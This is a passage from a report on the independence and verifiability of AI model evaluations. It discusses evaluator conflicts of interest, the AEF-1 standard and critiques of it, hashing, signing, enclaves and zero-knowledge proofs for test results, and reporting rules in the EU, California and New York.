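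None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, since the gap between its December score and Epoch's later one has other possible causes. OpenAI had paid for the test, but that evidently did not stop Epoch from publishing the lower score.

### Why one relationship label is too coarse

Epoch's run of the released o3 counts as third-party because Epoch is independent of OpenAI as an organisation. The label gives no hint that OpenAI owned the problems. Three results for OpenAI models show what is missing:

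| Result | Who wrote the test | Who paid for the test | Who ran it | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath, December 2024 | Epoch AI and contributors | OpenAI | OpenAI | First-party |
| o3 on FrontierMath, April 2025 | Epoch AI and contributors | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Third-party |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, June 2026 | METR and contributors | METR's donors | METR | Third-party |

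The second and third results have the same label, but the developer paid for the test only in the second. In both, the evaluator had also helped create the test, so it had an interest in the test's reputation. An evaluator may be slower to report that a test is faulty or too easy if it helped create that test.

Every Eval Ever has the same limitation, because its field "evaluator_relationship" describes only the evaluator's relation to the model's developer. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, a 2026 collection of comments on the schema, one reviewer asks why the field is only about the model and whether the relation to the dataset's creators is also of interest. Another comment proposes separate labels for results from the dataset's creator, the evaluation's creator, the model's creator and third parties, and notes that one company may fill all three creator roles.

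The same comment suggests recording the names of the evaluator, dataset creator, model creator and contributor instead. Software could then work out the relationships by checking which names match. This is the better design because it can represent any combination of roles and lets readers decide which relationships matter. But contributors will spell names differently, so "Google DeepMind" and "DeepMind" might count as separate organisations. A shared list of identifiers would prevent most of these errors.

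Republished scores add to the confusion. LLM Stats collects scores from elsewhere, and a contributor to the schema has proposed basing the relationship on whoever produced the original score, while still listing LLM Stats as the aggregator. According to EvalEval, the proposal and the wider complaint about inconsistent labels were still open in July.

Even a full list of names would not show who funded or influenced the work. The record should therefore also name whoever paid for the test and for the evaluation, and anyone who saw the answers in advance. Separate fields can cover the other interests in the first table.

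### Who can edit, delay or block the report

Control over a report's text can matter as much as who pays for the evaluation. A report should state who chose the evaluator and the questions, who saw a draft, and whether anyone outside the evaluator could change, delay or block the report. It should also give the permitted reasons for removing material and summarise the confidentiality terms.

OpenAI described its terms for evaluators in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Evaluators could publish freely about tests they had run independently on a released model. Results from testing before release were covered by a confidentiality agreement or needed prior approval. OpenAI and the evaluator agreed on any excerpts for the company's system cards, but OpenAI had the final say over what went in. It also showed evaluators the summaries it planned to publish. A favourable quotation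 in a system card could therefore be accurate and still leave out the evaluator's main reservation. Readers need a link to the full report, or a statement that the evaluator was not free to publish one.

A developer can also remove the evidence for an evaluator's conclusions without changing the conclusions themselves. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

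Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to speed up their research. That is a reasonable safety argument, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

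METR did publish criticism. KSL quotes its finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is good evidence that METR controlled its own conclusions, but there is equally good evidence that Anthropic limited what readers could verify. The record needs separate entries for control of the conclusions and control of the evidence, because a single field for "editorial independence" would hide that difference.

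An evaluator's conflicts of interest can also be confidential. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation, and the policy covers funding and relationships with AI companies as well as model access. If an evaluator can't name a client or donor, the report should say that the evaluator is withholding a relationship.

Company staff may also be reluctant to talk to outsiders. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An evaluator who relies on interviews should therefore report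 whether managers attended them and what protection the staff had.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the main attempt so far to turn these concerns into a form that evaluators can complete. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, published it on December 4, 2025. Transluce's *Governance* states that Transluce founded and chairs the group. Staff at METR contributed to the standard, according to METR (2025), and SecureBio co-developed it. The evaluators who adopt AEF-1 therefore also helped write it. Their experience probably made it more practical, but they had a reason to avoid rules that would exclude them.

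The standard covers five areas: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparency, and sensitive information. It ends with a checklist.

On access, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) shows that the 20-day guideline applies to "substantially novel systems", which leaves room for shorter tests of minor updates.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) includes a standard with clauses on conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Its third item covers equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator, and its fifth covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for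 the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator controlled by the developer therefore fails the standard, but one with other conflicts can meet Section 2.4 by disclosing them.

SecureBio has published its own practices under AEF-1's headings. The Forum's September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators, who work inside AI companies, is addressed to the companies and goes further in several respects:

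| AEF-1 area | SecureBio's practice | The Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Requests versions without safety filters or safety training; reports any serious shortage of access | Access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data |
| Conflicts of interest | No control by developers; no pay that depends on results; discloses funding or its absence | No ownership or governance by frontier AI companies, no other significant business with them, no pay that depends on findings |
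| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods; controls the analysis and text of its own reports | Full editorial control; protection from retaliation, including funding that survives unwelcome findings |
| Transparency | Discloses settings, results, access period and which tests are private | Public methods, findings and terms; direct communication with company boards |
| Sensitive information | Developers can point out confidential business information but can't hide poor performance; SecureBio reports whether redactions affect its conclusions | Time-limited redaction, only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety |

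SecureBio adds commitments that AEF-1 does not require. It publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and issues corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind. It also withholds the solutions to its private tests from developers and keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody. These two practices would have prevented most of the difficulty with FrontierMath.

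The AI Evaluator Forum also wants companies to use several evaluators and let them report where their conclusions differ. In mid-September Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. If its other business with Anthropic is significant, Accenture would fail the commercial rule in the Forum's letter, although under AEF-1 it might only have to disclose the relationship.

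### Bak-Coleman's objections

In the November post, Bak-Coleman traces connections between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds much research on catastrophic risks from AI. Wealthy donors invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider would "have materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full details.

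Bak-Coleman anticipates two objections in the post, that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. Bak-Coleman answers that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions, and that public confidence depends on how independent evaluators appear as well as how independent they are. The argument is persuasive as a case for disclosure but less so as evidence that evaluators are lenient, because a donor who worries about AI catastrophe may prefer alarming findings even while holding shares in an AI company. Readers therefore need to know both what a donor has invested in and what cause the donor supports.

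People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The December post critiques that document, and some of its objections are stronger than others.

The strongest objection is that the checklist asks only whether an evaluator is "simultaneously" employed by the developer. Someone who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and that the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. This information comes from the disclosures section of METR's own post, so the general duty to disclose made the talks public even though the specific question missed them. A better question would cover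 the last four years and any current job talks.

Another objection is that section 2.2 rules out control by the developer but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching that clause. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which took an investment from Anthropic in 2025 and agreed to assess OpenAI in 2026. The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a competitor's money could make an evaluator too harsh, so the record should cover rivals as well.

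Bak-Coleman illustrates the remaining objections with an invented evaluator who gives company shares to a sister. The evaluator then assesses the company with money from a charity whose founder invested in it, accepts a job at the company, and worries throughout about losing future access. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts. Questions about siblings, close friends and donors' investments would catch some of them, although small evaluators may struggle to find out what their donors own. A question about future access would tell readers little, because almost every outside evaluator wants to be invited back.

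### A small field with many ties

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave too few people able to do the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that because evaluators need expertise, "their careers have crossed" with those of company staff. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one project had close personal relationships with company employees. It says its conflict policy balances skills against potential bias.

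Two of the proposed rules, combined, could quickly shrink the pool of evaluators. A four-year limit on past employment would keep a researcher who recently left OpenAI from evaluating OpenAI. If the same rule covered direct competitors, that person couldn't evaluate Anthropic or Google either. Anyone who had recently left a leading developer would be ineligible to evaluate any of these companies while their technical knowledge was most current.

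Medicine has a less drastic solution. Bak-Coleman describes the rules of two American heart associations, which let panel members with a relevant tie, including a tie to a competitor, join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former employee explain the company's systems while others chose the tests, graded the answers and wrote the conclusions. The pool of evaluators is also wider than the specialist organisations, since academics, government agencies and civil society groups can serve, as the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR.

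A shortage of qualified experts justifies some conflicts of interest. An evaluator who uses a conflicted expert because nobody else is qualified should still disclose the conflict and that reason in the record.

### Disclosing a conflict and removing it

Removing a conflict of interest changes the evaluator's incentives, whereas disclosing it only helps readers interpret the report. Apollo Research removes such conflicts on a small scale by excluding anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

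Koivula and Tlaie propose a larger change to how evaluators are paid. AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference, and companies would be punished for retaliating. A company could then no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. But evaluators would still depend on the industry for money, and rotation would be difficult in specialised fields with only a few qualified groups.

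The fund alone would not guarantee future access, because a developer could still delay or limit access for an evaluator it disliked. If evaluators had a legal right of access, they wouldn't need the developer's permission. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would require laws mandating outside evaluations and specifying how extensive they must be.

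In the invented case, the outside evaluator's record of interests and control might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | The evaluator itself; the developer did not commission the work |
| Payment | None from the developer; the evaluator paid the normal price for $400 of API use |
| Ownership | No staff or known close relatives hold shares in the developer or its rivals |
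| Past employment | One of three staff left the developer 14 months ago; chose no settings and graded no answers |
| Prospective employment | No applications, talks or offers |
| Donors | One donor supplies 30% of income and owns shares in the developer |
| The test | A university group wrote it with a grant from the developer, which received all 500 answers |
| Future access | No agreement; the evaluator hopes to test the next model before release |
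| Draft review | The developer had ten days to report factual errors and could not edit, delay or block the report |
| Confidentiality | The developer's per-item file is confidential; the evaluator may publish totals from it |

The donor, the former employee and the hope of future access would all tend to bias the evaluator in the developer's favour, so they are unlikely to explain a score seven points below the developer's own. The entry on the test matters more because it shows that the developer had the answers before it reported 68%, so readers have reason to ask for the developer's contamination statement.

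## Linking the three records and withholding parts of them

The outside evaluator in the invented case now has a result record, a provenance record and an assurance record. A reader who starts from the 61% must be able to find the other two records and tell whether anyone has altered them. Some entries, such as the developer's per-item file, must stay confidential, so the links must also work when part of a record is withheld.

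### Identifiers, hashes and references

A good link includes a permanent identifier, which leads to the latest version of a record, and a content hash, which identifies one exact version because any edit to the record changes the hash.

The evaluator writes the provenance record first and puts its identifier and hash in the result record. The assurance record comes last and contains the result record's identifier and hash. The result record contains only the assurance record's identifier. If it also contained the hash, each hash would depend on the other and nobody could compute either. The assurance record's hash would also change whenever someone added a review, which may happen for years.

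Some tools for linking these records already exist. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how a score from the Every Eval Ever database can appear on a model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A badge beside the score links to the full record. A conversion tool checks the hashes of the records it downloads, then looks for scores already on the model's page. If it finds a different score for the same test, it flags a conflict for the contributor to review.

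The link contains the record's random identifier but no hash, so it can't show whether the file has changed since the contributor submitted it. So far, the tool handles only four of the more than 2,200 benchmarks in the database. Every Eval Ever keeps what it has on results, provenance and assurance in one file, so there are no separate provenance or assurance records to link to.

### Corrections that leave the original in place

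When the developer in the invented case admits in June that the 68% came from an older checkpoint, it should publish version 2 of its provenance record, with the date, the reason for the change and the hash of version 1. The result record stays the same and still contains the hash of version 1, so anyone can check what the developer claimed when it announced the score. Software that follows the permanent identifier will find version 2 and can show the correction beside the 68%.

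An error in the score is handled the same way. If the outside evaluator finds that its grader rejected ten correct answers, it publishes a second version of the result with 315 correct answers, or 63%, and marks the 61% as superseded. By contrast, when the scores in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed, readers had to compare saved copies to notice.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has a similar rule for the safety reports that developers send to regulators. An updated report must include a version number, the date and a log explaining how and why it changed. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* adds a link to every record so that readers can report errors.

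Sometimes an evaluator has to remove something, such as a person's name or instructions for making a weapon. The evaluator can delete the passage but keep the identifier, the date and the reason for the removal, so that nobody mistakes the gap for an oversight.

### The line that should travel with a score

The main objection to separate records is that they make it easier to quote a score without its caveats. In Hugging Face's format, for example, the file that puts a score on a model's page must give the benchmark, the task and the value, but the block that links to the full record is optional. A contributor can therefore publish a score without a link to the full record, even when one exists.

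Putting everything in one document would not solve this, because people copy the number and leave the document behind. It is more practical to attach a short line to every score, with enough information to prevent the worst misreadings. In the invented case, the two lines might be:

> The model scored 61.0% (305 of 500; 95% interval 57–65%) on test version 1.0.0, at medium effort with safeguards on. An outside evaluator, not paid by the developer, ran the test through the public API on May 11–12, 2026. The exact weights are unknown. The record number is R-61.

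> A checkpoint from January 12, 2026, two weeks older than the released model, scored 68.0% (340 of 500; 95% interval 64–72%) on version 1.0.0 of the test. The developer ran the test and had the answers. The settings are in record R-68, which was corrected in June 2026.

Each line draws on all three records and fits under a chart. Where there is room for only a few words, the evaluator should keep the test version, the model version, the name of whoever ran the test and the record number. A journalist or marketing department can still cut the line. Websites that collect scores have more control, and could print "no source given" beside any score without a link.

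### Signed model files and signed test runs

A digital signature can show who produced a file, which a hash can't. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing models. The signer's software hashes every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. According to the documentation for the signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, a user's software verifies the model by checking the signature, hashing the files again and comparing the results with the manifest. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard, has built it into two sites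 that distribute models, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle.

How much the signature reveals about the signer depends on the key. Anyone can create a self-signed certificate under any name. A company certificate ties the signature to an organisation. Signers can also use Sigstore, a service that links signatures to online identities and records each signing in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.

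Hashing takes little computing time. *NanoZK* (2026), a paper on a more demanding kind of proof, measured about 192 microseconds per hash for small blocks of data. Hashing a whole model takes longer because the software has to read every file. At one gigabyte per second, a 16-gigabyte model would take 16 seconds.

Signed files don't show which model an API served or how that model scored, so the evaluator can sign an attestation, a statement that it ran a certain process on identified inputs. The attestation would list the score and the hashes of the model files, questions, harness, settings and answers. For a hosted model, the evaluator would have to use the name the API gave instead of the hash of the model files.

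Evaluation software doesn't always produce such statements. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which presents a common format for evaluating agents, acknowledges that reports from the current release are unsigned, so anyone handling them could edit them. Hashes and signatures are planned for a later version.

An evaluator can make a signature more informative by signing the plan before the test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for government agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. The agency would sign and publish the hashes of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software in advance, so it couldn't change the rules after seeing the applications. A developer that did the same before running a benchmark couldn't choose the settings that gave the highest score afterwards, but it could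 still run the test five times under the announced settings and sign only the best result.

A dishonest evaluator can also sign an invented score. The signature would then prove who lied, which may deter some people, but readers still have to trust the signer.

### Evaluation inside protected hardware

Protected hardware reduces that dependence on the signer. Some processors can create an enclave, an isolated area with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a measurement of the software in the enclave with a key that never leaves the chip.

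Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to run a test when the developer won't share its weights and the evaluator won't share its questions:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that covers both.
2. The developer and evaluator check the statement. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the evaluator does the same with the test code and questions.
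3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. The chip signs a second statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, test code and questions. The enclave publishes this in a public log.

Users can later send prompts to a model in another enclave and receive a signed confirmation that the model is the one that was tested. In the invented case, this would have shown whether the public API was serving the January 12 checkpoint.

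The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same kind of processor without an enclave cost $2.61, and a graphics processor (GPU) cost $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the run without an enclave, and the ratio with the enclave is about 48. A 500-question test averaging 2,000 tokens per question would cost about $58 and take over six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on the GPU. The enclave run also required a compressed copy of the model, which scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on the GPU.

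GPUs with their own protected mode have since removed most of this overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the mode added about 21% to response times for one model and 27–30% for a larger one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives lower figures, under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost nothing for a 70-billion-parameter one. Large models need several GPUs, and the hardware available to Schnabl and colleagues did not support using several in this mode. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), current systems also encrypt the connections between GPUs.

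The same chain can include a language model that grades answers. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), one model checks another's output for leaks of private information. A signed statement confirms that the checking model gave the verdict on that exact output. An evaluator could use the same design to show which grader marked which answers.

Rerunning a test is an unreliable way to check its original result because the answers often change. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. A signed hash of the original output avoids this problem because nobody has to reproduce the output.

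Readers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whoever reviewed the enclave's software, and whoever has physical possession of the machine. Possession matters because, according to the survey, chip makers have kept overheads low partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. This is a serious weakness if the developer owns the machine and wants a high score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. But one insecure chip would then be enough to leak the weights or the questions.

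### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone ran a computation correctly without revealing the private data used, and it doesn't depend on trusted hardware. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues apply these proofs to test scores. They convert the model into arithmetic constraints, run the test normally and then generate a proof for each output. Each proof shows that weights with a published hash produced that output from the given input. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score without seeing the weights.

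The proofs show that a model with that score exists, but not that customers are using that model. A customer can challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same hash. The provider can send the answer first and produce the proof later, so the customer doesn't have to wait for a proof before each reply.

Proofs take much longer to produce than to check. In the 2024 experiments, proving one output of a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, while checking the proof took 2.69 seconds. Long answers are much harder to prove because each new token is a separate output. *DiFR* (2025) reports an estimate that zkLLM, a faster method, would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, one machine would need more than 50 years for a test with 500 such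 answers.

Cryptographic proofs of inference are getting faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference by a 7-billion-parameter model, while the paper's own method takes milliseconds. That method commits to all the intermediate values in the computation but reveals only a sample for checking, so it may miss an error outside the sample. It also reveals some of the weights. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reported proofs for 512 tokens that took 16 seconds for a 125-million-parameter model and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one. That system is designed to prove facts about training, but its speed suggests that proofs for short tests may soon be practical.

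| Method | What it proves | What readers must trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | The key's holder signed exactly these files | The link between the key and its owner | About 192 microseconds per small hash, from *NanoZK* |
| Signed test run | A named party vouches for this model, test and score | That party's honesty | Same hashing cost |
| Protected hardware | This software produced this score from these files | Chip maker, software reviewers, physical security | 21–30% slower on one GPU, from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
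| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights with this hash produced these outputs | The mathematics, the proof software and its setup | 388 seconds for one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |

Protected GPUs are currently the most practical of the stronger methods for a test of a closed model that gives long answers. Most evaluators could start signing their test runs now at almost no cost.

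### Why a valid signature doesn't make a test sound

All four methods can authenticate a bad result. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a developer trained its model on leaked questions, an enclave will correctly certify the inflated score. A valid signature would not correct the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified or HELM's zero score for Pythia's empty outputs.

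Signatures may mislead readers who take a "verified" label as a judgement on the test. The label should therefore specify what was verified, for example "score and model files verified; test not reviewed".

### Committing to a field before revealing it

Hashes can also show that an evaluator hasn't changed a number while keeping it secret. Suppose the outside evaluator also sent the model 500 dangerous requests, and the model complied with 37. The evaluator wants to withhold the number until the developer has repaired its safeguards, and to prove later that it didn't alter the number in the meantime. It can do this in four steps:

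1. Generate a salt *s*, a long random number, and keep it secret.
2. Write the withheld field as a statement *m*: "Record R-61, dangerous requests answered: 37 of 500".
3. Join the two, hash them and publish the result in the record: *C* = H(*s* ‖ *m*).
4. When the safeguards are ready, publish *s* and *m*. Anyone can hash them again and check that the result is *C*.

The evaluator can't switch to a lower number later, because finding another salt and statement with the same hash is practically impossible.

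Without the salt, the hash would hide almost nothing. Readers know the number is between 0 and 500, so they could hash all 501 possible statements and see which one matched. At 192 microseconds each, that would take about a tenth of a second. With a random 256-bit salt, they would also have to guess which of roughly 10⁷⁷ salts the evaluator used.

Unsalted hashes would also expose answer keys. *The Evaluation Context Protocol* describes a planned feature that would let evaluators store the expected answers as commitments that an agent's developers can't read. If the questions were multiple-choice with four options, the developers could recover the entire key from unsalted hashes with at most four guesses per question.

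Each field needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would let readers guess the other fields. The evaluator could also commit separately to each row of the per-item file. If the developer disputed the marking of one question, the evaluator could then reveal that row and keep the other 499 private.

A commitment can't stop an evaluator from lying at the start or refusing to reveal the number later. An evaluator could also publish several commitments with different numbers and reveal only the most convenient one. These problems are easier to control if the record allows only one commitment per field, gives a date for revealing it, and names a trusted body that holds a copy of the salt and the statement.

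### What the public, trusted bodies and developers should see

ISED proposes maximum transparency as the default and divides readers into three audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the results, but nothing that would help someone misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including weaknesses, so that they can fix them.

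The post gives three reasons for withholding material from the public. Some datasets contain dangerous information, such as questions and answers about building weapons. Findings from adversarial testing could serve as instructions for attackers. Test questions lose their value if developers train on them. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still explain how they made and validated it, and may be able to provide invented examples.

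The audiences don't form a simple ladder from least to most access. Applied to typical items in an evaluation, the three grounds lead to different patterns:

| Item | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, uncertainty, settings, conflicts of interest | Full | Full | Full |
| Private test questions | Description and invented examples | Full | Description and invented examples |
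| Wording of a successful attack on the safeguards | General description | Full | Full |
| Questions and answers about weapons | Description | After vetting, if needed for their work | After vetting, if needed for its work |

A developer should learn how an attack worked but shouldn't see private test questions, while a government institute may need both. This is another reason to set permissions for individual fields rather than whole records.

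ISED leaves decisions about withholding largely to the evaluator and doesn't propose a check on excessive secrecy. A partial remedy is to mark each omission with a visible entry that gives the ground for withholding, the bodies that can see the material, the date of the next review and a salted hash. Commercial secrecy is not among the post's three grounds for withholding, but is prominent in the laws that apply to developers.

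### What the EU, California and New York require

Three sets of rules now cover what leading developers must report about severe risks. The EU's rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice. California's, known as SB 53, are in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. For New York's RAISE Act, the publication duties are in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and the reporting duties are in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but their risk assessment duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

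| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Summaries of the safety framework and Model Report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Safety framework; at release, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | Almost the same as California |
| Authorities | Full Model Report by the time of release; more detail on request | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports | Same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours |
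| Permitted removals | Public version: sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. Authorities' version: only what national security law requires | Published documents: what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | Same as California |
| Explanation of removals | None required for the public summary | Nature of each removal and the reason, as far as the reason permits | Same as California |
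| Records kept | Documentation for at least 10 years after release | Unredacted text for five years | Same as California |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, linked to binding law | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Under the EU code, regulators receive much more than the public does. The Model Report must describe the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had, which is most of an assurance record. If the EU's AI Office asks, the developer must also supply random samples of inputs and outputs from an evaluation. The Model Report includes outside evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. A developer may send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith.

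The California and New York laws put more emphasis on publication but require little detail. A developer has to summarise its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but doesn't have to identify the test version, settings, checkpoint or access. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 confirms that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures, and gives the deadline for incident reports as 15 days.

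Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition wouldn't apply if the developer in the invented case advertised the 68% as the released model's score on an ordinary knowledge test, although advertising laws might.

The public can't obtain everything that developers send to New York, because the state exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public-records law. From 2028, the state office that receives these reports and summaries must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Martinez (2025) points out that California lets developers redact only published documents, which leaves them uncertain how to honour confidentiality agreements with the companies that help them build and evaluate models.

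The three also differ in legal force. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies can withdraw at any time but would still have to comply with the AI Act by other means. The enforcement powers due from August 2026 let the Commission demand information, examine models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

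Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)* lists the California law as in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing much of its text in March 2026. Under the amended law, a large developer can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still showed the January 2027 start date when its editors checked the text in late October. Both state laws face some political risk because President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*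 (2025).

Outsiders have no easy way to tell whether a redaction was justified. A separate bill published by the New York State Senate would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check redactions, among other things. Neither state's publication rules require developers to commit cryptographically to the text they remove. If a developer published a salted hash of each redacted passage, a verifier could confirm years later that the copy on file matched the text originally removed.

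## What published reports disclose, and whether standards improve them

California and New York require only summaries of risk assessments, so most of what readers learn about an evaluation depends on what the evaluator chooses to publish. Four surveys have measured these disclosures. Reuel and colleagues analysed the scores in their database on June 4, 2026, and Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports against their audit card template. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated whole companies on how much they disclose.

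| Survey | Sample | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | 101,955 scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations | Software checks which fields have entries |
| Staufer and colleagues | 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside evaluators | 0 (absent), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive) for each of nine features |
| Reed and colleagues | Chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025 | Each criterion satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied; the three authors settled disagreements together |
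| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies and their flagship models | One point for each of 100 disclosures; two scorers agreed on 89.4% of them |

### Settings and test details

Reuel and colleagues checked for the few settings needed to rerun a test. These were the temperature and the limit on output length, plus an evaluation plan and the limits on the run for tests of agents. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and none of the agent tests had the two extra fields. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers' entries included an average of 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outside evaluators' entries.

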